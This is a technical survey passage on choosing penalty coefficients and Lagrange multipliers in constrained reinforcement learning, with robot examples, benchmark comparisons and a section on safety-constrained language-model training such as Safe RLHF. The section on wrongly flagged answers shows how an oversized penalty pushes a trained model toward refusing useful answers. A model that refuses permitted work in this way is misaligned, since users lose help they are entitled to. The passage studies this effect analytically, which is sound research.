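Hazra and colleagues state that any η at least as large as the largest multiplier gives a solution to the constrained problem. This seems too strong, because the smooth curve has no kink. In the toy problem with the constraint x1 ≤ 0 and α = 0.5, the minimum is at x1 = 0 when η equals the multiplier, λ = 1. It moves to −0.24 when η = 2 and to −2.8 when η = 1,000. An oversized η keeps the policy below the limit by roughly α·ln(η/λ).

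Such a margin may be useful when cost estimates are noisy, and it grows slowly with η. For a constant multiplier and α = 0.5, an η a million times too large lowers the cost by about 7 units. However, the paper's bound on the worst-case error grows almost in proportion to η. The choice of α also depends on the scale of the cost. For the parcel robot with a limit of 0.001, α = 0.5 would make the curve almost straight between zero and the limit, so the method would in effect apply a weight to the cost itself.

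Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with other methods on three sets of simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the two sets where α was 0.5 or 1. On the navigation tasks, where α was 0.1, it often exceeded the limit but earned higher rewards. Separate tests on two simulated robots showed the same pattern, and raising α above 0.5 added little safety. These tests varied α and the cost limit but not η, so they provide little evidence about the effects of an oversized coefficient.

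### Charging only the episodes that exceed a budget

P3O and IP3O penalise the average cost over many episodes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, penalise individual episodes instead. They subtract λD from an episode's reward if its total cost D exceeds a budget. The agent also observes its accumulated cost, because a move that is harmless early in an episode can take the total over the budget later.

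In one worked example, an agent chooses between three routes. Two earn 8 at a cost of 5, and one earns 3 at a cost of 3. The cost budget is 4, and the agent must choose each route with a probability of at least 0.1. If the penalty applies to all routes, the agent prefers the lower-cost route only when λ exceeds 2.5. If the penalty applies only to the routes over budget, λ only has to exceed 1.

In both cases the agent then earns an average reward of 4. A limit on the average cost would let it earn 5.5 by taking the expensive routes half the time, for an average cost of exactly 4. A penalty on the excess average cost, as in P3O, makes that mixture optimal at any coefficient above 2.5.

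Jiang and colleagues prove that above a finite λ, every optimal policy keeps its average cost within the budget, but they don't claim that such a policy is the best one that stays within it. Their sufficient λ is the return lost by ruling out every over-budget episode, divided by the difference between the budget and the highest average cost that within-budget episodes can contribute. If some policy has a cost equal to the budget in every episode, that difference is zero and the theorem gives no finite λ.

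The method suits quantities that build up, such as battery use or time spent in a hazardous area. It has no advantage for the parcel robot, because a single fall exceeds any budget below 1 and the penalty becomes an ordinary M.

The formula can also produce very large numbers because it divides each penalty by γ^t, where t is the time step, to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty at step 500 by about 150 and one at step 1,000 by about 23,000. The return also drops suddenly at the budget, because an episode that only just exceeds it loses λ times its whole cost. A variant penalizes only the cost above the budget, which removes the drop.

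In a grid world with pits, λ values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 had much the same effect as no penalty. To avoid over-caution, the version based on DQN cuts λ by 5%, down to a set minimum, whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the budget. On two navigation tasks, a version based on another algorithm, SAC, met the cost limit and earned more reward than the other methods that did. It also rules out actions whose predicted cost is too high, which may explain part of its success.

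### Choosing a coefficient from noisy estimates

The designer of an exact penalty usually doesn't know the multiplier that c has to exceed. The simplest rule in the textbook chapter is to multiply c by 5 or 10 until the solution satisfies the constraint. Starting too low wastes runs and can lead the search away from the solution, while an excessive c makes the function hard to minimise. The designer can instead keep c slightly above a running estimate of the multiplier, but that estimate may be poor far from the solution. According to the chapter, such difficulties put these methods out of favour in the 1990s, but better rules for updating c have since revived them.

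Sampling noise adds a bias. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, about half of all batches will overestimate it and switch the penalty on, so the average penalty gradient is half its full strength even though the true excess is zero. Training settles where the average penalty gradient balances the gradient of the task reward. If the errors in the estimated cost are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and independent of the errors in the gradient, the point where training settles depends on c as follows.

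| c divided by the multiplier | Where the cost settles |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3σ above the limit |
| 2 | at the limit |
| 10 | 1.3σ below |
| 1,000 | 3.1σ below |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8σ below |

In theory, a penalty coefficient just above the Lagrange multiplier is enough to enforce the constraint, but here it leads to violations. A very large coefficient makes the agent more cautious than the designer asked for, though the agent's margin from the constraint boundary grows slowly as the coefficient increases.

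Rare outcomes cause a worse distortion. Suppose the robot's limit is one fall per thousand trips and each batch contains 100 trips. A single fall makes the estimated risk 0.01, ten times the limit, and a batch without falls gives an estimate of zero. The penalty therefore applies in exactly the batches that contain a fall, and its average effect is almost the same as that of a reward penalty with M = c. For any c well above 18, training then pushes the robot to give up the short route, even though the limit would allow it on one trip in ten. To avoid this, each batch must be large enough that a robot at the limit would normally fall several times, which means many thousands of trips.

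Like M, the coefficient c multiplies any noise in the estimated cost gradient. *CSPO* criticises P3O for relying on coefficients that can amplify errors in the gradient. When a batch's estimated cost is within the limit, the penalty is off and adds no noise, but if the policy makes full use of its limit, the estimate will exceed that limit in many batches.

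## Multipliers and augmented Lagrangians

An exact penalty needs a coefficient above the multiplier from the start. A multiplier method instead starts from a guess and corrects it after each batch of episodes with the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(K − d))

where K is now the measured cost and η is a step size. Between these updates, the policy trains on J − λK.

For the parcel robot with a limit of one fall per thousand trips, the right λ, or penalty per fall, is 18. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. It begins with the short route, whose risk is 0.009 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.9 per update and reaches 18 after 20 updates. The robot then switches to the long route, whose risk is 0.001 below the limit, and λ falls by 0.1 per update until the short route becomes the better choice again. From then on, the robot chooses the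 short route after about one update in ten.

The average of the policies over many updates matches the correct policy, which takes the short route on one trip in ten. But each individual policy either runs ten times the permitted risk or never takes the short route, and the designer gets whichever one training ends on. Even a perfectly adjusted multiplier doesn't fix this, because λ = 18 leaves the same tie between the routes as a fixed M does.

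### Why the multiplier overshoots

A real policy changes gradually, which causes a different kind of swing. The multiplier λ is in effect a running total of past excesses. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost holds steady when λ is 1. Each unit of λ above 1 lowers the cost by 5 per update, and each unit below 1 raises it by 5. Training starts with a cost of 45, λ at 0 and η at 0.02. The cost falls below 25 after seven updates, but by then λ is about 2.5, so the cost keeps falling and reaches about 1 five updates later. It then climbs again, and in this example the swings continue indefinitely without shrinking to zero.

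*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this delay as the root cause of the instability, which alternately produces violations and over-cautious policies. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability more to cost estimates that are inaccurate early in training and to an objective with many poor local optima. The example has neither problem and still oscillates, so the delay alone can cause oscillation.

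A multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls, because the cost can be far above the limit but no more than d below it. If an untrained parcel robot falls on 30% of its trips, λ gains about 30 per update at η = 100 and reaches about 300 after ten updates. Bringing it back down to 18 then takes at least 2,800 updates. Consistent with this, *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, claims that policies have trouble recovering from over-caution once penalties have grown, particularly when costs are sparse or all-or-nothing.

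With a limit of zero, λ can't fall, since K − 0 is never negative. Every accident in training permanently raises λ, including accidents the robot caused only because it was still exploring.

### PID control and a divided objective

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat the multiplier as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. Their method uses a PID controller, which combines three responses to the excess e = K − d:

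λ = max(0, k_P·e + k_I·(sum of all excesses so far) + k_D·max(0, latest rise in e))

The integral part, which sums past errors, is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional part, k_P·e, reacts immediately and falls to zero when the cost reaches the limit. The derivative part acts only while the cost is rising, so it can respond before the policy crosses the limit.

Adding only a proportional term of 0.05 to the earlier example brings the cost back to the limit after six updates. The cost then never falls below about 20, and its oscillations die out.

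Stooke and colleagues also divide the training objective by 1 + λ, which gives

(J − λK)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 18, the task reward has a weight of 1/19 and the cost has a weight of 18/19. The weights always add up to 1, so the combined gradient is never longer than the longer of the two gradients. A multiplier of a million therefore doesn't make the steps a million times too large.

However, the division doesn't change the relative weight of the task reward and the cost. At λ = 1,000,000, the task reward has a weight of about one in a million, so noise in the cost gradient can still obscure the task gradient. The condition number also stays the same, because the division shrinks every curvature by the same factor.

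PID control needs extra settings. Zhang and colleagues object that it lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better in practice than the plain rule.

### Adding a quadratic penalty

For the toy problem with two unknowns, the augmented Lagrangian method minimises

(x1 − 1)²/2 + (x2 − 1)²/2 + λx1 + ρx1²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to x1 to zero gives x1 − 1 + λ + ρx1 = 0, so

x1 = (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ)

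With λ = 0 this is the quadratic penalty alone, whose slope at the solution, ρx1, has to balance the pull of the objective. The augmented method lets λ take over that job by adding the slope to it:

λ ← λ + ρx1

Each update divides the remaining error, 1 − λ, by 1 + ρ. At ρ = 10, the method proceeds as follows.

| Round | λ | Violation x1 | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/11 | 11 |
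| 2 | 10/11 | 1/121 | 11 |
| 3 | 120/121 | 1/1,331 | 11 |

The multiplier adds only a linear term, so it doesn't change the Hessian. The violation in the third round is below 0.001, a level the quadratic penalty alone reached only with a condition number of 1,000. Changing λ doesn't affect x2, so all three rounds can fit within the 73 gradient steps that x2 needs at ρ = 10. At ρ = 999, x2 needs about 6,900 steps.

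### Limits instead of equalities

A cost limit is an inequality, K ≤ d, and the policy shouldn't lose anything for being well below it. The standard derivation introduces a slack variable s ≥ 0 and requires K − d + s = 0. The slack absorbs whatever room is left under the limit. For a given policy, the best slack is

s = max(0, d − K − λ/ρ)

Substituting this back removes s and leaves a penalty of

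(max(0, λ + ρ(K − d))² − λ²)/(2ρ)

with the update λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(K − d)).

The gradient of this penalty is max(0, λ + ρ(K − d)) times the gradient of the cost. The effective weight on an accident is therefore λ plus ρ times the current excess, so the quadratic term acts like the proportional part of a PID controller. The weight is zero only when the cost is at least λ/ρ below the limit. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, for example, the penalty starts to push the cost down once it comes within 5 units of the limit.

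For the parcel robot, let ρ be 10,000 and let λ start at 0. Under the best policy, the marginal penalty on risk equals 18, so the risk is 0.0018 above the limit and the robot takes the short route on 28% of trips. The update then sets λ to 10,000 × 0.0018, or 18. In the next round, taking the short route on exactly 10% of trips scores higher than any other share, because the quadratic term breaks the tie that a fixed M or a plain multiplier leaves. One update is enough here because the robot's expected return is linear in the share of trips on the short route.

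Whether ρ is moderate depends on the units of the constrained quantity. A ρ of 10,000 is much larger than the toy problem's 10, but it multiplies the square of a small probability, and at an excess of 0.001 it adds only 10 to the effective multiplier.

### How much curvature helps

Cheng and colleagues apply the augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The Lagrangian serves as an energy, and the policy should pick low-energy actions most often. They prove that near the limit, the quadratic term adds curvature of the form

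ρ∇Q_c∇Q_cᵀ

where Q_c is the expected cost after an action. They conclude that the energy becomes smoother, locally more convex and better conditioned.

This is the same kind of term as the ρAᵀA that made the quadratic penalty badly conditioned, so whether it helps depends on the size of ρ. For example, the problem of minimising −5x1² + x2² subject to x1 = 1 has a multiplier of 10. The plain Lagrangian with λ = 10 curves downwards in x1, so the solution is a maximum in that direction and a minimisation algorithm moves away from it. Adding ρ(x1 − 1)²/2 changes the curvature in x1 from −10 to ρ − 10, while the curvature in x2 stays at 2. At ρ = 12 the two curvatures are equal and the condition number is 1, the best possible value, but at ρ = 1,000,000 the condition number is about 500,000.

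Cheng and colleagues also state that the augmented version leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged once λ has its correct value. This claim seems too strong, because when λ is positive, the plain and augmented energies agree only for actions whose expected cost is exactly at the limit. With λ = 1 and ρ = 10, if an action's expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, the plain version adds 0.5 to its energy and the augmented version adds 1.75.

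The discrepancy matters because their penalty applies to each action separately, while the original limit applies to the average. The correct parcel policy mixes an action above the limit with one below it. Even when λ is 0, a per-action penalty with ρ = 10,000 lowers the short route's score to about 0.45, below the long route's 0.67. The robot would then have no reason to take the short route, although the limit allows it on one trip in ten.

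Cheng and colleagues report that their method achieved competitive returns in experiments, with consistently fewer violations than earlier methods. They also plot the energy for a simulated two-wheeled robot after 100 training episodes. The augmented version is smoother than the plain one, which is jagged with sharp curvature.

### A separate price for every state

In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues introduced Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), which adds the inequality form to PPO. They proved that a large enough finite ρ gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. APPO uses one multiplier per constraint, and each constraint applies to an average over whole episodes.

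Zhang and colleagues want the system to satisfy its constraints in every state, so they train a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. A single multiplier can be too high in a safe corridor and too low beside the stairs.

Using a network to represent the multiplier makes the swings worse in two ways. The network generalises, so a high multiplier at the stairwell door spreads to safe squares nearby. And once the robot stops visiting the door, later training can erase the high multiplier there, much as it erases what a DQN learned from old falls.

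The usual method changes the network's parameters in whatever direction raises λ in unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues point out that the network's own derivatives distort the size of this step. They instead calculate a target for each state x,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) measures how far the policy breaks the rule when it starts from x. The network then learns to predict the targets by ordinary regression, as a critic learns to predict returns. They report that their algorithm beat other safe-learning methods on both safety and return. In the same experiments, APPO's approach did little to calm a network of multipliers and often lowered task performance.

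They also prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. A simple choice for F is the discounted number of violations. Because this can't be negative, exact updates can never lower λ. Their framework also allows measures such as reachability functions, which can be negative when the system has a margin of safety, so λ can fall again.

### One coefficient with two jobs

In the standard augmented Lagrangian, ρ sets both the size of the immediate correction and the step size of the multiplier. *CSPO* argues that this coupling can make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate when training is noisy, as it is in deep reinforcement learning.

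The parcel robot shows how serious this could be. Suppose the robot's true risk is exactly at the limit of 0.001 and each batch has 1,000 trips. A batch contains one fall on average, but about 8% of batches contain three or more. With three falls, the measured excess is 0.002, and at ρ = 10,000 the update raises λ from 18 to 38, even though the true risk does not exceed the limit. With a separate step size of η = 100, the same batch would raise λ by only 0.2.

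Classical theory largely avoids this problem because it assumes that the method measures the constraint exactly and nearly solves the inner problem before each update of λ. Many implementations also raise ρ whenever the violation fails to shrink, which will sometimes happen by chance when the estimates are noisy. If each increase is tenfold, five such rounds raise ρ from 10 to a million.

PID control avoids the coupling by giving the immediate response and the running total separate coefficients. CSPO, short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, also keeps a separate step size for λ. Its quadratic term is

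(α/2)·max(0, K − d)² / (‖∇K‖² + ε)

where ∇K is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To a first approximation, the shortest change in parameters that brings the cost back to the limit has length (K − d)/‖∇K‖. The gradient of the CSPO term is α times that long, so α sets what fraction of the way back to go.

Dividing by the squared gradient also makes the correction almost the same whether the designer counts falls per trip or per million trips. Near the limit, the term adds a curvature of at most about α, which is between 0 and 1, in the direction that changes the cost. This keeps the quadratic penalty from becoming ill-conditioned.

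However, the method depends on good estimates of ∇K. If the estimate is close to zero, the division produces a very large weight, so the implementation clamps the weight and averages it over updates. The paper lists sparse and discontinuous costs as a limitation, and these include the cost of a rare fall down the stairs.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose the mailroom opens onto the stairs, and the robot falls on at least one trip in 500 whatever it does. A limit of one fall in 1,000 trips is then infeasible. The excess over the limit never drops below 0.001, so at η = 100 the multiplier grows by at least 0.1 per update for as long as training continues, and passes a million within 10 million updates. With the augmented update at ρ = 10,000, it passes a million within 100,000 updates.

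The designer ends up with the enormous penalty they wanted to avoid choosing. Noise from the penalty now swamps the task reward, and the multiplier λ has no correct value to converge to. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the steps bounded, but the gradient from the parcel reward shrinks towards zero, and the policy in effect trains only to minimise falls.

The multiplier can settle when a limit is achievable but requires giving up many deliveries, unlike when the limit is impossible to meet. If the long route carries a risk of one in 1,000, idling carries none, and the limit is one in 2,000, the best policy delivers on half of its trips. The multiplier can then settle at about 670, the value at which delivering and idling score equally. The designer can use a high but stable λ to gauge the deliveries lost to the limit.

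If λ is still climbing steadily at the end of training, the limit may be infeasible, a warning that a fixed M can't provide. It's also possible that a suitable policy exists but training hasn't found it. The designer can investigate by training a policy on the cost alone. If even that policy's cost stays above the limit, the limit is probably too strict for the task or for the network.

Capping λ stops its growth, but a multiplier that stays at its cap is a fixed penalty whose size the designer has to choose. The convergence proof in *CSPO* assumes such a cap. Its bound on the number of updates can grow with the seventh power of the cap, because the cap also enters the bounds on slope and curvature. Doubling a large cap could multiply the bound by 128. This is a worst case, and actual training may slow down much less. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues assumes that some policy meets the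 limit.

### Penalties, barriers and multipliers compared

*CSPO* compares these families by testing 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems. It uses five random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. In five tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward and incurs costs for going too fast. In the other four, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding unsafe areas.

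EPO represents the penalty methods and penalises cost above the limit with a learned mixture of linear and quadratic terms. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit from below. The plain and PID multiplier methods are both versions of PPO. Each cell gives the average return near the end of training, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | EPO | IPO | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | APPO | CSPO |
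|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,755 (13.9) | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,746 (13.1) | 6,270 (30.4) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,093 (25.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,102 (10.9) | 1,826 (23.8) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 1,340 (12.1) | 186 (27.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
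| Swimmer | 41.9 (19.2) | 45.3 (25.6) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) | 74.7 (2.6) | 91.4 (4.8) |
| Car Goal | 25.1 (25.2) | 27.4 (27.1) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point Button | 6.4 (24.3) | 7.9 (28.6) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 9.0 (25.2) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point Goal | 20.2 (24.6) | 23.4 (27.5) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |

On the ninth task, Car Button, nearly every method had a low return. CSPO reached 0.70 at a cost of 23.4, and the best other method within the cost limit reached 0.3 at 24.8. EPO got 0.14 at 24.2, and the plain multiplier got 0.52 at 25.8. IPO had a higher return, 1.13, but at a cost of 34.7. The PID multiplier got −1.36 at 32.7.

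CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, but simpler methods beat it most clearly on HalfCheetah. The PID multiplier earned about 40% more there while staying within the limit, and FOCOPS, which also has an adjustable multiplier, earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. Even EPO did slightly better than CSPO, at a lower cost.

EPO met the limit on eight tasks, and on four of the five movement tasks its cost was about half the limit. That looks like over-caution, but the experiment didn't vary EPO's coefficient, so it can't show whether the coefficient was too large. P3O, which uses an exact penalty, came much closer to the limit on Hopper, with a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks. The barrier is infinitely high at the limit only in theory, and the logarithm is undefined for a policy that starts above the limit or jumps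 over it.

The evidence for augmented Lagrangians is stronger on recovery from violations than on return. When a policy exceeded the limit, APPO took about 3 to 5 rounds of training on average to get back under it, depending on the task, while the plain multiplier took between 5 and 26. But APPO had more violations than the plain multiplier on four tasks and fewer on five, so its quadratic term shortened violations more reliably than it prevented them. Its final return was lower than the plain multiplier's on Ant and HalfCheetah, where both methods stayed within the limit.

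PID control had a similar pattern. It recovered faster than the plain multiplier on seven tasks and had more violations on seven. Its returns on three of the navigation tasks were very poor, perhaps because one set of coefficients didn't suit both kinds of task.

The researchers tested their own method with settings that favoured it. They chose α = 0.85 for movement tasks and 0.3 for navigation, while the published settings give each rival a single penalty coefficient or multiplier step size for both. A version that adjusted α automatically was about as safe as the tuned one but didn't consistently earn more reward. Many of the gaps are small relative to the spread between seeds. On Ant, CSPO scored 3,232 ± 85 and the plain multiplier 3,134 ± 92. On Humanoid, the gap between CSPO and the best rival that stayed within the limit is clearer.

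The benchmark also provides little evidence about CSPO's main objection to augmented Lagrangians. The settings for APPO list a ρ of 0.2 and a separate multiplier step size of 0.035, so this version apparently didn't use one coefficient as both the penalty weight and the step size. And an agent can learn from plenty of violations in a task with a limit of 25 per episode, unlike in a task where an accident happens once in 10,000 episodes.

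### Starting values and step sizes

With a multiplier, the designer no longer has to choose M, but still has to choose an initial λ and a step size. *CSPO* varied both on a navigation task and a movement task. With the plain multiplier, a high initial λ often made the agent persistently over-cautious, and a low one could lead to long violations or swings in cost. The step size also strongly affected stability. The CSPO method reached similar returns for initial values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 its return was lower and it left part of its cost allowance unused. A λ of 0.1 would be negligible for the parcel robot, where the right value is 18, but costs in the CSPO tasks add up to 25 or more per episode, so even a small λ has a large effect.

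*SB-TRPO* likewise describes results with penalties and multipliers as highly sensitive to their settings. Each paper promotes a competing method. The classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues is more encouraging, since most of the step sizes they tried reached the target. But they were also arguing for a position, and their program could measure the constraint exactly at every step.

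## Large penalties in language-model training

The parcel robot starts with a nearly random policy, but a language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins. Developers want it to keep that ability, so they combine several signals. For the robot's delivery notes, a reward model scores how useful each note is, and a classifier, or a cost model trained on human judgements, scores the note for forbidden content. A further term subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training.

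The KL term lets a designer calculate how much a penalty M suppresses forbidden text, and the M needed is small.

### The effect of M at the optimum

Let R(y) be the total reward for an answer y, including any penalty, and suppose the policy can give each answer any probability. Expected reward minus the KL term is highest when R(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability between two answers would raise it. Solving for π gives

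π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use this formula for the best policy at a fixed set of weights.

Subtracting M from the reward of a forbidden answer multiplies its probability by exp(−M/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 0.05 this factor is exp(−20M), which shrinks very quickly as M grows.

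| M | Factor on a forbidden answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^(−8,700,000) |

If 1% of the reference model's notes are forbidden and those notes are otherwise no better than the rest, a penalty of M = 1 reduces the forbidden share to about one in 50 billion. A larger M can't produce a measurable improvement.

M must also offset any extra reward that forbidden answers receive. If they score 0.5 higher than other answers, M must be about 0.96 to reduce their share from 1% to one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction adds only 0.115 to the required M. The parcel robot could avoid a rare fall only by giving up the whole short route, but a language model can drop the forbidden answers and keep the others. The KL penalty for removing 1% of the reference model's answers is only about 0.0005 in reward.

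An oversized M still affects training. To reach the exact optimum, the network would have to lower the log-odds of a forbidden answer by 20 at M = 1 and by 20 million at M = 1,000,000. Each sampled violation also produces a gradient proportional to M, unless the algorithm normalises rewards within a group. In that case, the penalty makes the normalised reward differences among the other answers negligible.

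### Wrongly flagged answers

The same factor applies to harmless answers that the classifier consistently flags by mistake. This matters most when the classifier flags every useful answer to a prompt, because the policy then moves towards refusing.

For example, suppose a useful answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and the reference model refuses once in a thousand attempts. If the classifier flags the useful answers but not the refusal, the optimal policy refuses half the time at M = 1.35. At M = 2, it gives a useful answer only about twice in a million attempts. If the classifier also flags the refusal, every response loses the same amount, so M has no effect on the optimal policy.

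Increasing M cannot eliminate violations that the classifier misses. If 1% of the reference model's notes are forbidden and the classifier misses 5% of those, about one note in 2,000 will still be forbidden however large M is. If the missed notes also score 0.1 higher than ordinary ones, they become about seven times as common under the KL formula.

A designer can reduce the effect of borderline mistakes by making the penalty proportional to the classifier's score. Suppose M = 1 and two equally useful answers score 0.49 and 0.51. A penalty that applies in full above 0.5 makes the second answer about 500 million times less likely relative to the first, while a proportional penalty makes it 1.5 times less likely. Neither version protects a harmless answer that the classifier scores close to 1.

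### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought cost limits and multipliers into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They used these judgements to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost model learns to score the more harmful of two answers higher, and to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones.

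Dai and colleagues first write the rule as a limit on every answer, then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because they consider the stricter version hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The average limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Training adjusts the multiplier λ by

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. They split the KL term equally between the reward and the cost, so its coefficient after the division stays at 0.05 whatever λ is. Leaving aside an extra supervised loss, the optimal policy then weights each answer by

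exp((r − λC)/(0.05(1 + λ)))

where r is its reward and C its cost. A very large λ therefore can't suppress costly answers without limit. If two answers have equal rewards and costs that differ by 1, the costlier one loses a factor of about 22,000 at λ = 1, and of about 500 million as λ grows without bound. Helpfulness meanwhile loses its influence. A reward advantage of 1 makes an answer 22,000 times more likely at λ = 1, but only 1.2 times more likely at λ = 99.

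The update rule itself can make λ grow out of control, because each step in ln λ is proportional to λ. With α = 0.04 and an average cost that stays 1 above the limit, λ takes 24 updates to get from 1 to above 10 and only five more to pass a million. Capping λ prevents this. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting multipliers to a bounded range doesn't change a constrained problem, as long as the range includes a correct multiplier and some policy meets all the limits by some margin.

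Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The researchers collected new preference data in each round and wrote new attack prompts from the second round on, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

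They also tested fixed penalty weights, training with the reward r − νC for seven values of ν and having GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match the multiplier here. The parcel robot's two routes tied at the correct weight, but the KL term breaks such ties, so each weight has a single optimal policy. But the right weight is hard to find. In an example from Li and colleagues, a risky answer is worth 1 and a safe one 0, the reference model gives the risky answer 30% of the time, the limit on risky answers is also 30%, and β = 0.05. A weight of exactly 1 on risky answers keeps their share at 30%. By the KL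 formula, a weight of 0.9 raises it to 76% and a weight of 1.1 lowers it to 5%. A grid that jumps from 1 to 2 could easily miss the best value.

*Safe RLHF* also doesn't establish how sure a developer can be that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises this objection, noting that a measured average can fall below the limit by chance. It adopts a framework that bounds the probability of wrongly concluding that the model meets the limit.

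### Steadier multipliers

Li and colleagues try to stop the multiplier from oscillating so that the last policy of a training run, and not only the average over the run, is close to optimal. Their optimistic method predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to correct the actual updates. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum when the policy can assign any probabilities. For a neural network, they prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the approximation errors.

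In the language-model experiment, 2g_t − g_(t−1) replaces the multiplier's ordinary gradient g_t, which adds g_t − g_(t−1) to the gradient at each update. Over many updates, these differences sum to the latest gradient plus a constant, so the method in effect adds a PID controller's proportional term to ln λ.

On the two-answer example, the optimistic method converged but the standard one did not. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety limit and finished with better reward and safety scores than the standard version. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. Their step size for the policy was about five times the one Dai and colleagues used, and their step size for the multiplier was at least twelve times as large. The experiment shows that the optimistic method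 tolerates large step sizes, but not how much it gains over a carefully tuned multiplier.

### Setting the weight after training

A developer can also apply the cost weight without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a frozen model and use them to estimate the weight λ at which the KL-regularised policy would just meet the cost limit. A binary search can find this λ because the policy's average cost never rises as λ increases. When a user sends a prompt, the system uses best-of-N selection, generating several answers and returning the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost.

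For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. With smaller values, the average cost exceeded the limit, while larger values met the limit but reduced helpfulness. Raising λ to 2.0 made answers only marginally less harmful and noticeably less helpful, according to separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the answers about the same at every λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models, which may explain why its ratings didn't reflect the trade-off. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of the methods compared, but it requires training the model.

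In best-of-N sampling, increasing the penalty M has no effect once M exceeds the largest difference in reward among the samples, because the system already picks an unflagged answer whenever there is one. If half of a model's answers are forbidden and the classifier is accurate, ten independent samples will all be forbidden about once in a thousand times. The system then has to return a forbidden answer, unless the developer lets it refuse.

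A huge λ also makes the calibration unreliable. The method estimates each average by weighting sampled answers by exp((r − λc)/β), so at a large λ nearly all the weight falls on the sample with the lowest cost. The sampling error in the paper's guarantee contains the factor

exp(4(R + ΛC)/β)

where R and C bound the reward and the cost, and Λ is the largest weight in the search. With R = C = Λ = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 10^69, which no realistic number of samples can offset. This is a worst case, and the estimates in practice were evidently good enough to find a useful λ. Even so, a designer shouldn't set the upper end of the search at a million just to be safe.

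### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed coefficient, but apply it only to the excess over the limit. Their policy maximises

J_R − λ·max(0, J_C)

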